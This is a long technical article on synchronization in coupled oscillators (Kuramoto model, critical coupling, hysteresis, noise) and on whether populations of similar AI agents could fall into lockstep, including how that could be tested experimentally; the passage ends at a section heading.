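# Synchronization transitions in coupled oscillators and populations of similar AI agents

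## What synchronization is and what is asked about AI agents

Synchronization occurs when units that each repeat a cycle, such as metronomes, heart cells or flashing insects, come to keep a common rhythm because they affect one another's timing. Its mathematical theory dates largely from the 1970s. The best-known result is that a large population stays disordered when its units influence one another weakly, but a collective rhythm can appear once that influence is just above a threshold. In the last year or two, researchers have begun to apply the theory to populations of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model receives a description of its situation and selects the next action.

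### Fireflies, and the terms they illustrate

In the 1960s the biologists John and Elisabeth Buck caught fireflies in Thailand and took them back to their hotel room. According to the magazine Nautilus, the insects blinked separately at first, then in twos and threes, and finally all together, though nobody had set a beat for them.

Later experiments show more exactly how being in a group changes a firefly's flashing. Sarfati, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-temporal reconstruction of emergent flash synchronization in firefly swarms*, put one male of a North American species into a dark tent and added more every 15 minutes until there were 40. The lone male flashed steadily within each burst, about every 0.45 seconds, but his bursts came at irregular intervals of 12 seconds to a minute. With five males in the tent, most bursts involved at least two insects flashing at the same moments.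 With 15, the bursts came regularly, about every 12.5 seconds, as they do in the wild. The regular interval between bursts therefore appeared only in a group. Because the team never removed fireflies, some had been in the tent longer by the time the group was larger, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of group size from that of time in the tent. The finding about regular bursts also calls for some caution because *Expression of concern* (Behrens and Weigel, 2024) reports problems with the experimental data in a 2023 paper on them from the same laboratory, though the notice covers only that later paper.

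The theory describes such a population with a few quantities. A unit's phase is its position in its cycle, written as an angle. If a firefly flashes at 0°, it is halfway to its next flash at 180° and flashes again at 360°. A unit's natural frequency is the rate at which it would cycle if nothing influenced it, which is roughly the rate at which a single male firefly flashes when left alone in the dark. Diversity is the spread of the units' own tendencies, which for fireflies are their natural frequencies. Coupling strength, written K, is how strongly each unit's state affects the others' motion or choices.

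Two people clapping show how K and diversity work against each other. Suppose one of them, alone, claps 120 times a minute and the other 126. If neither adjusts, the faster one gains a full clap on the slower every ten seconds. To stay in step, the faster one has to slow down a little and the slower one has to speed up. If the most they will adjust adds up to less than six claps a minute, the faster one keeps pulling ahead. In a crowd, the same thing happens among hundreds of people at once, and whether they synchronize depends on how large K is compared with the spread of their natural rates.

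Coupling is harder to observe than frequency because it shows only when something disturbs a unit. According to CU Boulder's *In a South Carolina swamp, researchers uncover secrets of firefly synchrony* (2026), researchers tested this in another firefly species, *Photuris frontalis*, by showing single males a dim LED that blinked at a fixed rate, somewhere between once a second and once every 300 milliseconds. A male often made his next flash sooner if the LED blinked just before he did, and later if it blinked just after. A light far from his own rhythm usually had no effect. In *Type-II phase response dynamics facilitate synchronization in Photuris frontalis fireflies*, Martin, Nechyporenko and colleagues used hundreds of these trials to build a phase response curve, which gives the shift in timing that a stimulus causes at each point of the cycle. The work had not passed peer review when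 they presented it in March 2026. Because the LED did not respond to the firefly, the trials measure only one direction of an influence that runs both ways in a swarm.

### Measuring order

The order parameter, r, measures how well the phases of a population line up. Draw each unit as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase, and average all the arrows. The length of the average arrow is r. For N units with phases θ₁ to θ_N,

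$$r e^{i\psi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j}$$

where ψ is the direction of the average arrow, that is, the population's average phase. Identical phases give r = 1. Phases spread evenly around the circle cancel and give r = 0.

| Arrangement of phases | r |
|---|---|
| All identical | 1 |
| Spread evenly over a quarter of the circle | 0.90 |
| Two equal groups, a quarter of a cycle apart | 0.71 |
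| Spread evenly over half the circle | 0.64 |
| 100 independent random phases | about 0.09 on average |
| Two equal groups, half a cycle apart | 0 |

Even a population with no coupling has a small positive r, because chance never spreads phases perfectly evenly. This r is on average about 0.89 divided by the square root of N, which is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.22 for 16. With 16 units, values above 0.3 occur roughly one time in four. An r of 0.3 is therefore good evidence of order among 100 units but almost none among 16.

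The bottom row of the table shows a different problem with r. As explained on the teaching site Math Insight, r is also 0 when the units form clusters that balance one another, so r alone cannot distinguish a population split into two tight, opposed camps from noise. The usual remedy is to double every angle and compute the same average again. The two camps then coincide, and this second measure, r₂, is 1. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) use both measures in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* because a population of agents may well divide into two.

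All of this requires knowing the phases. A simulation provides them directly, but an observer of a firefly swarm sees only flashes and loses track of each insect after a second or so. Sarfati, Gaudette and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical analysis reveals the onset of synchrony in sparse swarms*, therefore asked how often flashes would coincide by chance. Their cameras recorded an average of 0.099 flashes per video frame. If the insects flashed independently, about one frame in 220 would contain two or more flashes. Frames with many flashes were about ten times as common as would be expected under independence. An observer can make the same comparison for any population whose members act only occasionally, including programs that sometimes place an order or send a message. The comparison can rule out independence, but it cannot identify what made the units coincide.

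### Gradual and abrupt onset

The critical coupling is the coupling strength at which collective order first appears. Order can appear there in two ways. In a continuous transition, r grows from zero once K passes the threshold, like a lamp on a dimmer that stays dark for the first part of the turn and then gradually brightens. In an abrupt transition, r jumps by a finite amount, like a lamp on a slowly pressed rocker switch that goes from dark to full brightness at one point. With such a switch, the lamp usually goes out at a different position from the one at which it came on. This is an example of hysteresis, in which the threshold for entering a state differs from the threshold for leaving it. Between the two thresholds, the state of the population depends on its history.

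A continuous transition can still be steep. In the standard theory, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto began in 1975 and which the next section derives, r grows just above the threshold as the square root of the excess coupling. *Stability of incoherence in a population of coupled oscillators* likens this to a second-order phase transition, a change of state without a jump. The square-root curve is vertical at zero, so r rises steeply at first, doubling between 1% and 4% above the threshold. An experimenter who tries only a few values of K could easily mistake this rise for a jump. In small populations, chance fluctuations blur the threshold and can hide a real jump.

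The word "sudden" is also ambiguous. A transition can be abrupt in coupling, meaning that a tiny change in K produces a large change in r, and still take a long time. A population can also synchronize within seconds even though the transition is continuous, if something has just pushed K far past the threshold. People who worry about sudden lockstep are mostly thinking of speed, but the theory's thresholds are values of K.

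### Three ways to act alike

Lockstep here means most of a population taking the same action at nearly the same time, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for prediction, and an audience at an open-air concert can illustrate the possible causes.

When a concert audience applauds at the end, the clapping may drift into a common beat because each person hears the others and adjusts. The theory of synchronization was developed for this kind of mutual influence (a later section covers experiments on applause).

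Earlier in the evening it rained, and several hundred people opened umbrellas within a minute, without needing to look at their neighbours. Rain is a shared signal, meaning an input that all units receive and that their actions need not affect. Here, opening umbrellas has no effect on the rain. The firefly and its LED are another example.

Now suppose the audience sits on a temporary stand and begins to stamp. The stand sways a little, the swaying shifts everyone's timing, and the better-timed stamping makes the stand sway more. People could fall into step this way without seeing or hearing one another. This is feedback through a shared state, in which units influence one another by changing something they all respond to. Metronomes on a suspended platform, which Nautilus gives as an example of coupling, often synchronize this way.

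The border between mutual influence and feedback through a shared state is not sharp. In a big enough crowd, people hear a roar that everyone contributes to rather than individual clappers, and one could call that roar a shared state. The same equations often describe both. But a stand has its own weight and sway frequency, which can shift the threshold. The remedies also differ, since bolting the stand to the ground stops the swaying but not the applause.

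The most important distinction here is between synchronization and a common response to a shared signal. Suppose each member of the audience opens an umbrella at some personal level of rain, regardless of what others do. If the rain builds from drizzle to downpour over an hour, the umbrellas go up over an hour; if it builds in ten seconds, they go up within ten seconds. Diversity is the same in both cases and K is zero, so the suddenness comes entirely from the rain. There is no critical coupling to compute, and any value inferred from the umbrellas would reflect only the rain. Real crowds mix the causes, since a person who is unsure about the drizzle may open an umbrella because others have. Putting each person in a separate booth under the same sky would separate the causes, because any umbrellas that still went up would be responses to the rain alone.

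### The claim about AI agents

Language-model agents can act alike because they read one another's messages, receive the same news item, or set prices in a market that all of them watch. Ezaki and colleagues mention pricing agents in a common market, logistics agents on one supply network, and software agents that negotiate and vote. They stress that each agent's action changes what the others observe next. Many such agents may also be copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. If diversity is what prevents synchronization, these copies should need very little coupling to synchronize.

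That suggests a falsifiable claim that if many similar agents receive common inputs, they suddenly fall into lockstep at a point we can compute beforehand from their coupling strength and diversity.

Part of the literature comes close to assuming that AI agents behave like oscillators. *Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) treats them as oscillators in Kuramoto's model and concludes from simulations that stronger coupling increases synchronization even among very different agents. But the simulated agents behave like oscillators because they follow oscillator equations. Only experiments with language models can show whether a model that reads text and picks an action behaves this way too.

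The claim also combines "common inputs" with a critical coupling, which are separate in the concert example. Common inputs are a shared signal, whereas a critical coupling requires that the agents affect one another. If 90% of a set of trading agents would each sell after reading a certain headline, even without seeing the others, then 90% of them selling at once is no evidence of coupling. It would be evidence of coupling if more of them sold, or they sold sooner, when they could see what the others did.

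A fair test therefore begins with agents in isolation. The experimenter gives each agent the shared input many times and records what it does and when. These records show how diverse the population is and how much lockstep to expect from the shared input alone. Most agents have no cycle and so no natural frequency. Their diversity is instead the spread in how readily they act, and the share of the population taking the same action within a short window replaces r.

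Coupling has to be measured separately. The counterpart of the LED is to show a single agent controlled pictures of what the others are doing, vary them, and record how its choices shift. In the set-up of Ezaki and colleagues, agents have positions on a circle and may step forward, stay or step back. The experimenter picks the step length, K, but how an agent's choice of step depends on the others' positions is a property of the model that no setting in the program fixes. The influence that agents have on one another depends on both, so reading K off the software is not enough.

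Researchers compute the critical point from these measurements and record it before running any population. They then run populations of several sizes, raising the coupling in small steps through the predicted value and lowering it again to look for hysteresis. In a control, the agents receive the same inputs but cannot see one another. Ezaki and colleagues describe the core of such a test in their discussion. A model of the agents' responses is fixed, used to generate new collective behaviour under conditions not used to fit it, and compared with real populations. Replaying a recorded sequence of situations to the agents would not be enough, because their actions would not change later situations and the feedback would be missing.

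Such a prediction is most likely to fail in the step from one agent to many. A firefly in the LED trials saw one light, and CU Boulder notes that in the wild it usually sees dozens. In standard models, phases start out scattered and gradually draw together, but Sarfati and colleagues found that the males who joined a burst in the tent were in step from their first flash. Agents may depart from the standard models in other ways. Their synchronization might grow steadily with coupling and show no threshold, or it might begin at a value of K far from the computed one. The agents might split into two groups. The control population, whose members cannot see one another, might also move together just as much as the rest, in which case coupling would not explain the synchronization.

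## The Kuramoto model: how a critical coupling arises

### From biological rhythms to one equation

Winfree (1967), in *Biological rhythms and the behavior of populations of coupled oscillators*, treated crickets, fireflies and pacemaker cells as large populations of cycling units, each of which responds to the population's average. Theorists call this a mean-field model. Each unit's influence on the others varies over its cycle, as a firefly's light does, and so does its sensitivity to their total influence. This is realistic, but it makes the model hard to solve. No one worked out which collective states the model has at which parameter values until Ariaratnam and Strogatz (2000), in *Phase Diagram for the Winfree Model of Coupled Nonlinear Oscillators*, did so for a special case. One of these states is "oscillator death", in which units stop cycling.

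Yoshiki Kuramoto found a simpler version, which he published in 1975 in a conference paper of three pages. In his model the influence of one unit on another depends only on the difference between their phases:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\Big[\sin(\theta_1-\theta_i)+\sin(\theta_2-\theta_i)+\cdots+\sin(\theta_N-\theta_i)\Big]$$

The left side is the speed at which unit i moves through its cycle. Without coupling, this speed is its natural frequency, ω_i. The sum adds a correction for each of the other units. If unit j is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and unit i speeds up, and if j is slightly behind, i slows down. The correction is largest when the two are a quarter of a cycle apart, and it vanishes when they are in step or exactly opposite. Dividing by N keeps the total influence on a unit from growing with the size of the population. K is a frequency, the most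 by which a perfectly aligned population could speed up or slow down one member.

For the two people who clap 120 and 126 times a minute, N is 2, and the equation gives the phase difference φ between them as

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \Delta\omega - K\sin\varphi$$

where Δω is the difference between their natural rates. They can keep φ constant only if K is at least Δω, which reproduces the earlier limit of six claps a minute. At exactly that value the faster person claps a quarter of a cycle ahead of the slower. At K = 12 the lead shrinks to 30°, a twelfth of a cycle. So units that have locked to a common frequency still differ in phase, and r stays below 1.

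Real units have voltages or chemical concentrations rather than just a phase. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, explain how to reduce the fuller description to phases. If a unit has a stable cycle and returns to it quickly, a weak push changes only its timing, by an amount given by its phase response curve. (The firefly trials with an LED measured such a curve.) Because the push is weak, the phase difference between two units hardly changes during one cycle, so one can average the push over the cycle. The average depends only on the phase difference. It can be written as a sum of waves with one, two, three or more periods per cycle, and Kuramoto kept only a single sine wave with one period.

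### The pull of the average

The sum over N units reduces to a single term. To see this, take the definition of the order parameter, multiply both sides by $e^{-i\theta_i}$ and compare the imaginary parts. The sum turns out to equal $N r\sin(\psi-\theta_i)$, so that

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + Kr\sin(\psi-\theta_i)$$

The other units' phases now enter only through r and ψ. In effect, the average phase ψ pulls on every unit with the same strength, Kr, which is greater when the population is more aligned. In a disordered population the units' influences cancel, so there is almost no pull even when K is large.

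### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that the population is very large and has settled into a state with constant r. Let g(ω) be the density of natural frequencies, and suppose that it is symmetric with a single peak. Measure frequencies from that peak and phases from ψ. Each unit then obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega - Kr\sin\theta$$

The pull can offset a frequency difference of at most Kr, which divides the population into two groups. Units with |ω| ≤ Kr are locked. They settle at a fixed angle θ from the average phase, where sin θ = ω/(Kr), with the naturally faster units ahead and the slower ones behind. Units with |ω| > Kr drift, repeatedly overtaking the locked units or falling behind them. Their speed varies because the pull opposes them in one half of the cycle and helps them in the other.

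The alignment that all these units produce must equal the r we started from, because otherwise r would not be constant. Drifting units add nothing to it. A fast one spends most of its time around a quarter of a cycle ahead, where the pull opposes it most, and a correspondingly slow one spends most of its time a quarter of a cycle behind, so the two cancel. A locked unit contributes the cosine of its angle, which is $\sqrt{1-(\omega/Kr)^2}$. Adding up the locked units gives the self-consistency condition

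$$r = \int_{-Kr}^{Kr}\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\omega}{Kr}\right)^2}\;g(\omega)\,d\omega$$

With r = 0 there is no pull, nothing locks and r remains 0, so disorder is always consistent with itself. To find where a second solution first appears, let r become very small. The window from −Kr to Kr is then so narrow that g(ω) is practically g(0) throughout. What remains of the integral is the area of half an ellipse with half-width Kr and height 1, which is πKr/2. The condition becomes

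$$r = \frac{\pi}{2}\,g(0)\,K\,r$$

and, after division by r, gives the critical coupling:

$$K_c = \frac{2}{\pi g(0)}$$

The critical coupling arises from a feedback loop. A little order arises by chance, pulls on every unit, and locks those closest to the central frequency. These units add to the order, and the stronger pull locks units further from the centre. While r is small, the locked units generate K/K_c times as much order as is needed to hold them in place, so the order dwindles if this ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Growth stops once the pull has locked most of the units near the centre and reaches frequencies that few units have.

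### A worked example

The Lorentzian distribution is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the familiar Gaussian. Its formula is

$$g(\omega) = \frac{\gamma}{\pi(\omega^2+\gamma^2)}$$

where γ is the half-width, the distance from the centre at which the density has fallen by half. Its peak is g(0) = 1/(πγ), so K_c = 2γ. For this distribution one can solve the self-consistency condition at every K, not only near the threshold, and the answer is r = √(1 − K_c/K). With γ = 0.5 the threshold lies at K = 1:

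| K | r | Pull, Kr | Share of units locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 3.46 | 91% |

The right side of the self-consistency condition shows the loop at work. At K = 2, an r of 0.1 locks enough units to generate an r of 0.19, and an r of 0.5 generates 0.62. But an r of 0.9 generates only 0.76, and the two sides balance at 0.71. At K = 0.9, an r of 0.1 generates just 0.09, and the order dies out. (These rounds are a way of reading the condition and do not correspond to steps in time.)

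Suppose the natural clapping rates in a crowd have a Lorentzian spread around 120 a minute with a half-width of 3. The critical coupling is then 6 claps a minute. If K is 6.6, the crowd's average rhythm pulls on each person with a strength of about 2 claps a minute. The 37% of people whose own rate lies between 118 and 122 lock, and the other 63% stay out of time. *From Kuramoto to Crawford* (Strogatz, 2000) likewise describes a threshold above which some oscillators synchronize spontaneously while others remain incoherent. For nearly everyone to lock, the coupling must be several times the critical value.

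For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), and K_c is about 1.6σ. If we choose σ so that the Gaussian has the same half-width as the Lorentzian in the table, 0.5, its threshold is 0.68 instead of 1. The threshold is lower because K_c depends only on g(0), the density of units at the central frequency, and the Gaussian has a higher density there. Predicting a threshold therefore requires g(0), and a general measure of spread can mislead. (A Lorentzian has no finite standard deviation.) g(0) is also hard to estimate from a small population. If 20 of 100 units fall in a narrow band around the centre, chance makes both the count and the computed K_c uncertain by about 20%.

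The threshold depends on both coupling and diversity, and *Functional role of synchronization* (Mehta and Meyn, 2025) draws it as a boundary in a plane with these two quantities as axes. For a Lorentzian population, the boundary is the straight line K = 2γ. A population can cross this line at fixed K if its members become more alike.

### Independent noise

So far each unit's phase, without coupling, has advanced at a constant rate. We now add noise of strength D, which gives each unit's phase an independent random wandering with variance 2Dt after a time t.

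The effect on the threshold follows from three rates. Start a Lorentzian population in perfect alignment with the coupling switched off. The differences in frequency alone would make r decay as $e^{-\gamma t}$, and the noise alone would make it decay as $e^{-Dt}$, so together they destroy order at the rate γ + D. Coupling builds it up. When the phases are nearly evenly spread, the pull raises r at the rate Kr times the average of sin²θ, which is one half. Order therefore grows if K/2 is greater than γ + D, and the threshold is

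$$K_c = 2(\gamma + D)$$

When γ = 0.5, adding noise with D = 0.25 raises the critical coupling from 1 to 1.5. A coupling of K = 1.1, which gave r = 0.30 without noise, then produces no order. The critical coupling depends on the simple sum γ + D only for the Lorentzian, but independent noise makes synchronization harder for any frequency distribution with a single symmetric peak.

Without noise, identical oscillators have no coupling threshold. Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, recount the proof that identical Kuramoto oscillators converge to a single phase from almost every starting state. The exceptions are arrangements such as perfectly even spacing around the circle, which any small disturbance breaks up. With noise of strength D, identical oscillators synchronize only if the coupling K exceeds 2D. Copies of one language model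 may therefore need more than the slightest coupling to synchronize, because a model usually selects its words partly at random. This randomness would work against synchronization, as differences between the copies would, if each copy draws independently, but not if all copies share the same random draws.

### A single equation for r

The self-consistency argument gives the values at which r can stay constant, but not how r reaches them. For a long time, theorists could calculate how r changes over time only in special cases. John David Crawford's equation held close to the threshold, where r is small, and the method of Shinya Watanabe and Steven Strogatz required identical natural frequencies. Ott and Antonsen (2008), in *Low Dimensional Behavior of Large Systems of Globally Coupled Oscillators*, removed both restrictions for an infinite population.

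Ott and Antonsen began with the density of units at each natural frequency ω and phase θ. For every ω, this density is a sum of waves with one, two, three and more crests around the circle. Each wave's coefficient affects the next, which gives an infinite chain of equations. They considered only densities in which the coefficient of the nth wave is the nth power of a single number, α. With this form, every equation in the chain reduces to the same equation for α, so a population that starts in this form stays in it. The restriction is a natural one because complete disorder and Kuramoto's partly locked state both satisfy it.

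There is still a different α for every natural frequency, and r comes from averaging α over all of them. For a Lorentzian distribution, a standard theorem about complex functions replaces this average with the value of α at one complex frequency. The entire population then obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \left(\frac{K}{2}-\gamma\right)r-\frac{K}{2}r^3$$

Ott and Antonsen choose units in which γ is 1, so their threshold appears as K = 2. In the first term, as before, coupling builds order at the rate K/2 and diversity disperses it at the rate γ. The cubic term stops the growth at r = √(1 − 2γ/K), which agrees with the self-consistency argument.

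The equation also gives the time a population takes to synchronize. Suppose γ is 0.5 radians per second and r starts at 0.01, about the level that chance produces among 8,000 uncoupled units. Then r reaches 90% of its final value in about 10 seconds at K = 2, about 83 seconds at K = 1.1, and ten minutes at K = 1.01. In this model, a population just above the critical coupling therefore synchronizes slowly as well as weakly.

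Ott and Antonsen also extend the method to a population that receives a rhythmic outside signal of strength Λ. If the signal has the population's central frequency, then r settles where

$$\gamma r = \frac{1}{2}(Kr+\Lambda)(1-r^2)$$

With K = 0, the signal alone produces order without a threshold, and r is Λ/(2γ) when Λ is small. The same signal has a much larger effect when coupling is just below the critical value, even though the population is still too weakly coupled to synchronize by itself. For γ = 0.5 and Λ = 0.02, r is 0.02 without coupling and 0.16 at K = 0.9, an eightfold increase.

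Ott and Antonsen (2009), in *Long Time Evolution of Phase Oscillator Systems*, showed that under weak conditions the special form captures the long-run behaviour of r even when the population starts in a different state. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Order parameter analysis for low-dimensional behaviors of coupled phase-oscillators*, identify two remaining limits: the population must be infinite, and the interaction may contain only the first harmonic. Work on relaxing such limits continues with *Exact Low-Dimensional Reduction Theory for Populations of Stuart--Landau Oscillators* (2026), which deals with oscillators whose amplitude can change as well as their phase.

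### What mathematicians have proved

Kuramoto's derivation finds a partly ordered state above K_c, but it does not prove that a population would leave disorder or stay in the new state. Strogatz and Renato Mirollo gave the first rigorous results on this in *Stability of incoherence in a population of coupled oscillators*. They showed that the disordered state is unstable above K_c, so small amounts of order grow. Below K_c, disorder is only neutrally stable: in the full description of the population, small disturbances neither grow nor die away. Even the slightest independent noise makes it stable.

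Runners on a circular track show how disorder can be neutral in this way. If they start in a bunch and each keeps a constant speed, the bunch spreads out, but anyone who knew all the speeds could still work out where everybody began. Likewise, information about a disturbance survives in the individual phases while r, an average, falls towards zero. Ott and Antonsen credit Strogatz, Mirollo and Paul Matthews with later proving that a small r decays exponentially below the threshold and grows exponentially above it, as Kuramoto and Ikuko Nishikawa had predicted.

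Because of the neutral disturbances, the usual mathematical tools also could not show that a stable ordered state branches off at K_c. Hayato Chiba proved that it does in *A proof of the Kuramoto conjecture for a bifurcation structure* (2010), which appeared in a journal in 2015, forty years after the model. Later work extended the analysis, for example to oscillators with inertia in *Stability and bifurcation of mixing in the Kuramoto model with inertia* (2021). The threshold is therefore proven for an infinite population, but whether it applies to a real population depends on how well the model's assumptions fit.

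### The assumptions

The model assumes weak coupling, meaning that interactions can slightly shift a unit's timing but can't knock the unit off its cycle or change what it does. Without this assumption, phase alone no longer describes a unit, and the averaging that produced a function of the phase difference fails. A program that reverses its decision after one message would violate the assumption.

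It also assumes that every unit influences every other equally, so r and ψ can summarize the whole population's influence on each unit. If units respond only to a few neighbours, each is subject to a different local average, and a single r can no longer describe the pull on all of them.

The derivation above assumes that the interaction is a sine and that the distribution of natural frequencies is symmetric with one peak. Units could instead respond most strongly to small phase differences, or be drawn to the opposite phase as well as the same one. Such interactions contain additional harmonics, which can change the kind of order that appears. The next section covers interactions and frequency distributions with other shapes.

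Finally, the theory assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, chance fluctuations in r blur the threshold, so K must be some way above critical before order is recognizable. Among 100 uncoupled units, r exceeds 0.21 in about 1% of snapshots, and in the Lorentzian example the predicted r exceeds that level once K is about 5% above critical. With 16 units, the corresponding level is 0.54, and K has to be about 40% above critical. An experiment with 16 agents could therefore miss a real transition, or find one well above the true threshold, even if every other assumption held exactly.

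## Which predictions survive a change of model

No real population meets all of Kuramoto's assumptions, so it matters which of his results depend on them. Writers on synchronization often call those results universal. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, for example, attribute synchronization in biology, physics and engineering to "a set of universal mathematical principles". The word can mean at least three things here: that a threshold exists, that r grows as the square root of the distance above the threshold, or that the threshold can be computed beforehand, as in K_c = 2/(πg(0)).

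A prediction that AI agents will suddenly synchronize requires a threshold with a computable value, but not the square-root law. If "suddenly" means that r jumps, the prediction contradicts that law, under which r grows continuously from zero. Anyone who predicts a jump therefore has to say which departure from the standard model produces it.

### Flat and two-peaked spreads

In Kuramoto's model, order stops growing when the pull reaches frequencies that few units have. A uniform spread of natural frequencies between −γ and γ removes this limit. Its density is 1/(2γ), so K_c is 4γ/π. As long as the pull Kr is smaller than γ, an order of r locks enough units to generate an order of r × K/K_c, however large r already is. Just above K_c, growing order therefore keeps locking new units at the same rate until all are locked, when Kr equals γ and r is π/4, about 0.79.

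Pazó's *Thermodynamic limit of the first-order phase transition in the Kuramoto model* describes the whole population locking in one step. Above the jump, the further increase in the order parameter r scales as the excess coupling to the power 2/3. There is no hysteresis, because the locked state disappears at the same coupling strength K at which the disordered state becomes unstable.

According to *Transition to Collective Oscillations in Finite Kuramoto Ensembles* (2017), among symmetric spreads with a single maximum, only those with a plateau in the middle produce a jump. The plateau need not cover the whole range. One of Pazó's examples is a hat-shaped spread, twice as dense in the inner half of the range as in the outer half. By the argument above, r then jumps to π/6, about 0.52, when the units in the inner half, two-thirds of the total, lock. The rest have all joined once K is 24%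 higher than at the jump. If the plateau is slightly rounded, r rises steeply but continuously instead of jumping.

A population may also contain two kinds of unit. Martens, Barreto and colleagues (2008), in *Exact Results for the Kuramoto Model with a Bimodal Frequency Distribution*, solved the case of two equal Lorentzian peaks of half-width γ, centred at a distance d on either side of the average frequency. The combined curve has a dip in the middle only if d exceeds 0.58γ. For d up to γ, disorder becomes unstable at

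$$K_c = \frac{2(\gamma^2+d^2)}{\gamma}$$

which is 2/(πg(0)) again. But with the dip, order appears abruptly and with hysteresis. As the pull grows, it reaches frequencies that are more common than those at the centre, so the feedback loop strengthens as order builds up.

With γ = 1 and d = 0.9, the formulas of Martens and colleagues give a jump in r from 0 to 0.53 when K rises past 3.62. When K falls again, r stays above 0 until K reaches 3.39, then drops from 0.34 to 0. The density in the middle is only 11% lower than at the peaks, a dip too small to detect in a sample of 100 units. Measurements of those units could therefore give a rough K_c without showing whether the onset is gradual or abrupt. Pazó and Montbrió (2009) showed in *Existence of hysteresis in the Kuramoto model with bimodal frequency distributions* that a small dip may cause no hysteresis if it is very narrow rather than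 very shallow.

Once d exceeds γ, each peak synchronizes by itself, and the threshold stays at 4γ however far apart the peaks are. A single Lorentzian population would need only K = 2γ, but each group is half the population and exerts half the pull, so it needs twice the coupling. The two groups run at different frequencies, so r rises and falls as they move in and out of phase. Stronger coupling merges them. For tight groups far apart, this happens near K = 2d, the same condition as for two people clapping at rates that differ by 2d. When d lies between γ and 1.81γ, the merged population becomes disordered as K falls without first splitting back into two groups.

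Kuramoto guessed that order in a two-peaked population would start at the peaks, which would make K_c equal to 2/(πg), with g evaluated at a peak. For d = 0.9 this gives 3.21, but the population has no ordered state at that coupling. The guess becomes accurate only when the peaks are far apart. All these cases therefore have a threshold that one can compute, but the formula for one peak does not always work for two. Martens and colleagues checked their results against simulations of 10,000 oscillators and found the same kinds of transition for two Gaussian peaks.

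### The form of the response

The square-root law is a poor candidate for a universal law because it depends on Kuramoto's pure sine interaction, and real interactions usually contain higher harmonics too. Suppose one unit influences another by sin φ + b sin 2φ, where φ is their phase difference and b is positive. The second term draws a unit towards the opposite phase as well as towards the same one. Hiroaki Daido found in 1994 that r then grows in direct proportion to the excess coupling, so the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2. Crawford (1994), in *Scaling and singularities in the entrainment of globally-coupled oscillators*, reached the same exponent by a different method. Crawford and Davies, in *Synchronization of globally-coupled phase oscillators*, conclude that proportional growth is typical and that interactions with a single harmonic are "special and very atypical".

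The exponent matters when estimating a threshold by extrapolation. If r follows the square-root law, a plot of r² against K is a straight line that reaches zero at K_c. If r instead grows in proportion to K − K_c, a straight line through values of r² measured 10% and 20% above the threshold reaches zero almost 7% above K_c.

Independent noise restores the square-root law very close to the threshold. Crawford found that r varies as √(s(s + D)), where s is the rate at which a small amount of order grows and D is the noise strength. This means r grows roughly as the square root of s while s is smaller than D, and roughly in proportion to s once s is larger. For a Lorentzian spread with γ = 0.5 and D = 0.05, the threshold is K = 1.1 and the change occurs at about K = 1.2.

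The second harmonic does not change K_c if b is below 1, because a disordered population responds to each harmonic separately. If b is above 1, order first appears as two opposed groups, at K = 2/(πb g(0)), and shows up in r₂ but not in r.

A late response affects the threshold more. If every unit responds as though the others were an angle α behind their true phases, Crawford's formula for a Lorentzian population becomes

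$$K_c = \frac{2(\gamma+D)}{\cos\alpha}$$

A phase lag of a sixth of a cycle doubles the coupling threshold for synchronization. At a quarter of a cycle, the cosine of the lag α is 0 and small amounts of order die out at every coupling strength, so the prediction that a threshold exists also fails.

For identical units without noise, Polyanskiy and colleagues proved in 2025 how far synchronization at any positive coupling extends beyond the sine interaction. They consider units whose influence is sin φ multiplied by e^(c cos φ), so that a positive c gives more weight to units with nearby phases. Almost every starting state leads to a single phase if c is at least −0.16. Below −2/3 this is no longer true in large populations. For large positive c, the units quickly form about √c clusters, which take a long time to merge. At c = 100 an observer might see some ten clusters and an r near 0, and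 wrongly conclude that the coupling was below critical. (The equation is a simplified picture of how signals move through the layers of one language model, so it does not describe agents that exchange messages.)

### Responses to groups

So far each unit has responded to the others one at a time. Skardal and Arenas (2019), in *Higher-order interactions in complex networks of phase oscillators promote abrupt synchronization switching*, added interactions among three and four units, in which the effect of one unit on another depends on the phases of further units. For a fully connected population with a Lorentzian spread of half-width 1, they obtain

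$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r+\frac{1}{2}\left(K_1+K_g r^2\right)r\,(1-r^2)$$

where K₁ is the ordinary coupling between pairs and K_g is the combined strength of the group interactions. In effect, the coupling grows with r. A similar response would come from concertgoers who ignore scattered clapping but readily follow a clear beat.

When r is near 0 the group term is negligible, so disorder still becomes unstable at K₁ = 2. The onset is continuous if K_g is below 2. At higher K_g, r jumps, reaching 0.77 when K_g = 5. The population then stays synchronized until K₁ falls below 2√(2K_g) − K_g, which is about 1.32 for K_g = 5. For K_g = 10 this lower threshold is −1.06, so group interactions can keep the population synchronized even when pairwise interactions are repulsive. Skardal and Arenas found similar hysteresis loops in simulations on a map of connections among 242 regions of the macaque brain.

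A population in the range between the two thresholds can look safely disordered. At K₁ = 1.8 and K_g = 5, an r below 0.26 dies away, but an r above 0.26 grows to 0.75. A brief shared signal that aligns the units past 0.26 would leave them synchronized after the signal had gone. The upper threshold is then a misleading safety margin, and an experimenter who only raised the coupling from disorder would never find the lower one. (Inertia, which gives power-grid generators hysteresis, creates the same difficulty.)

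### Who influences whom

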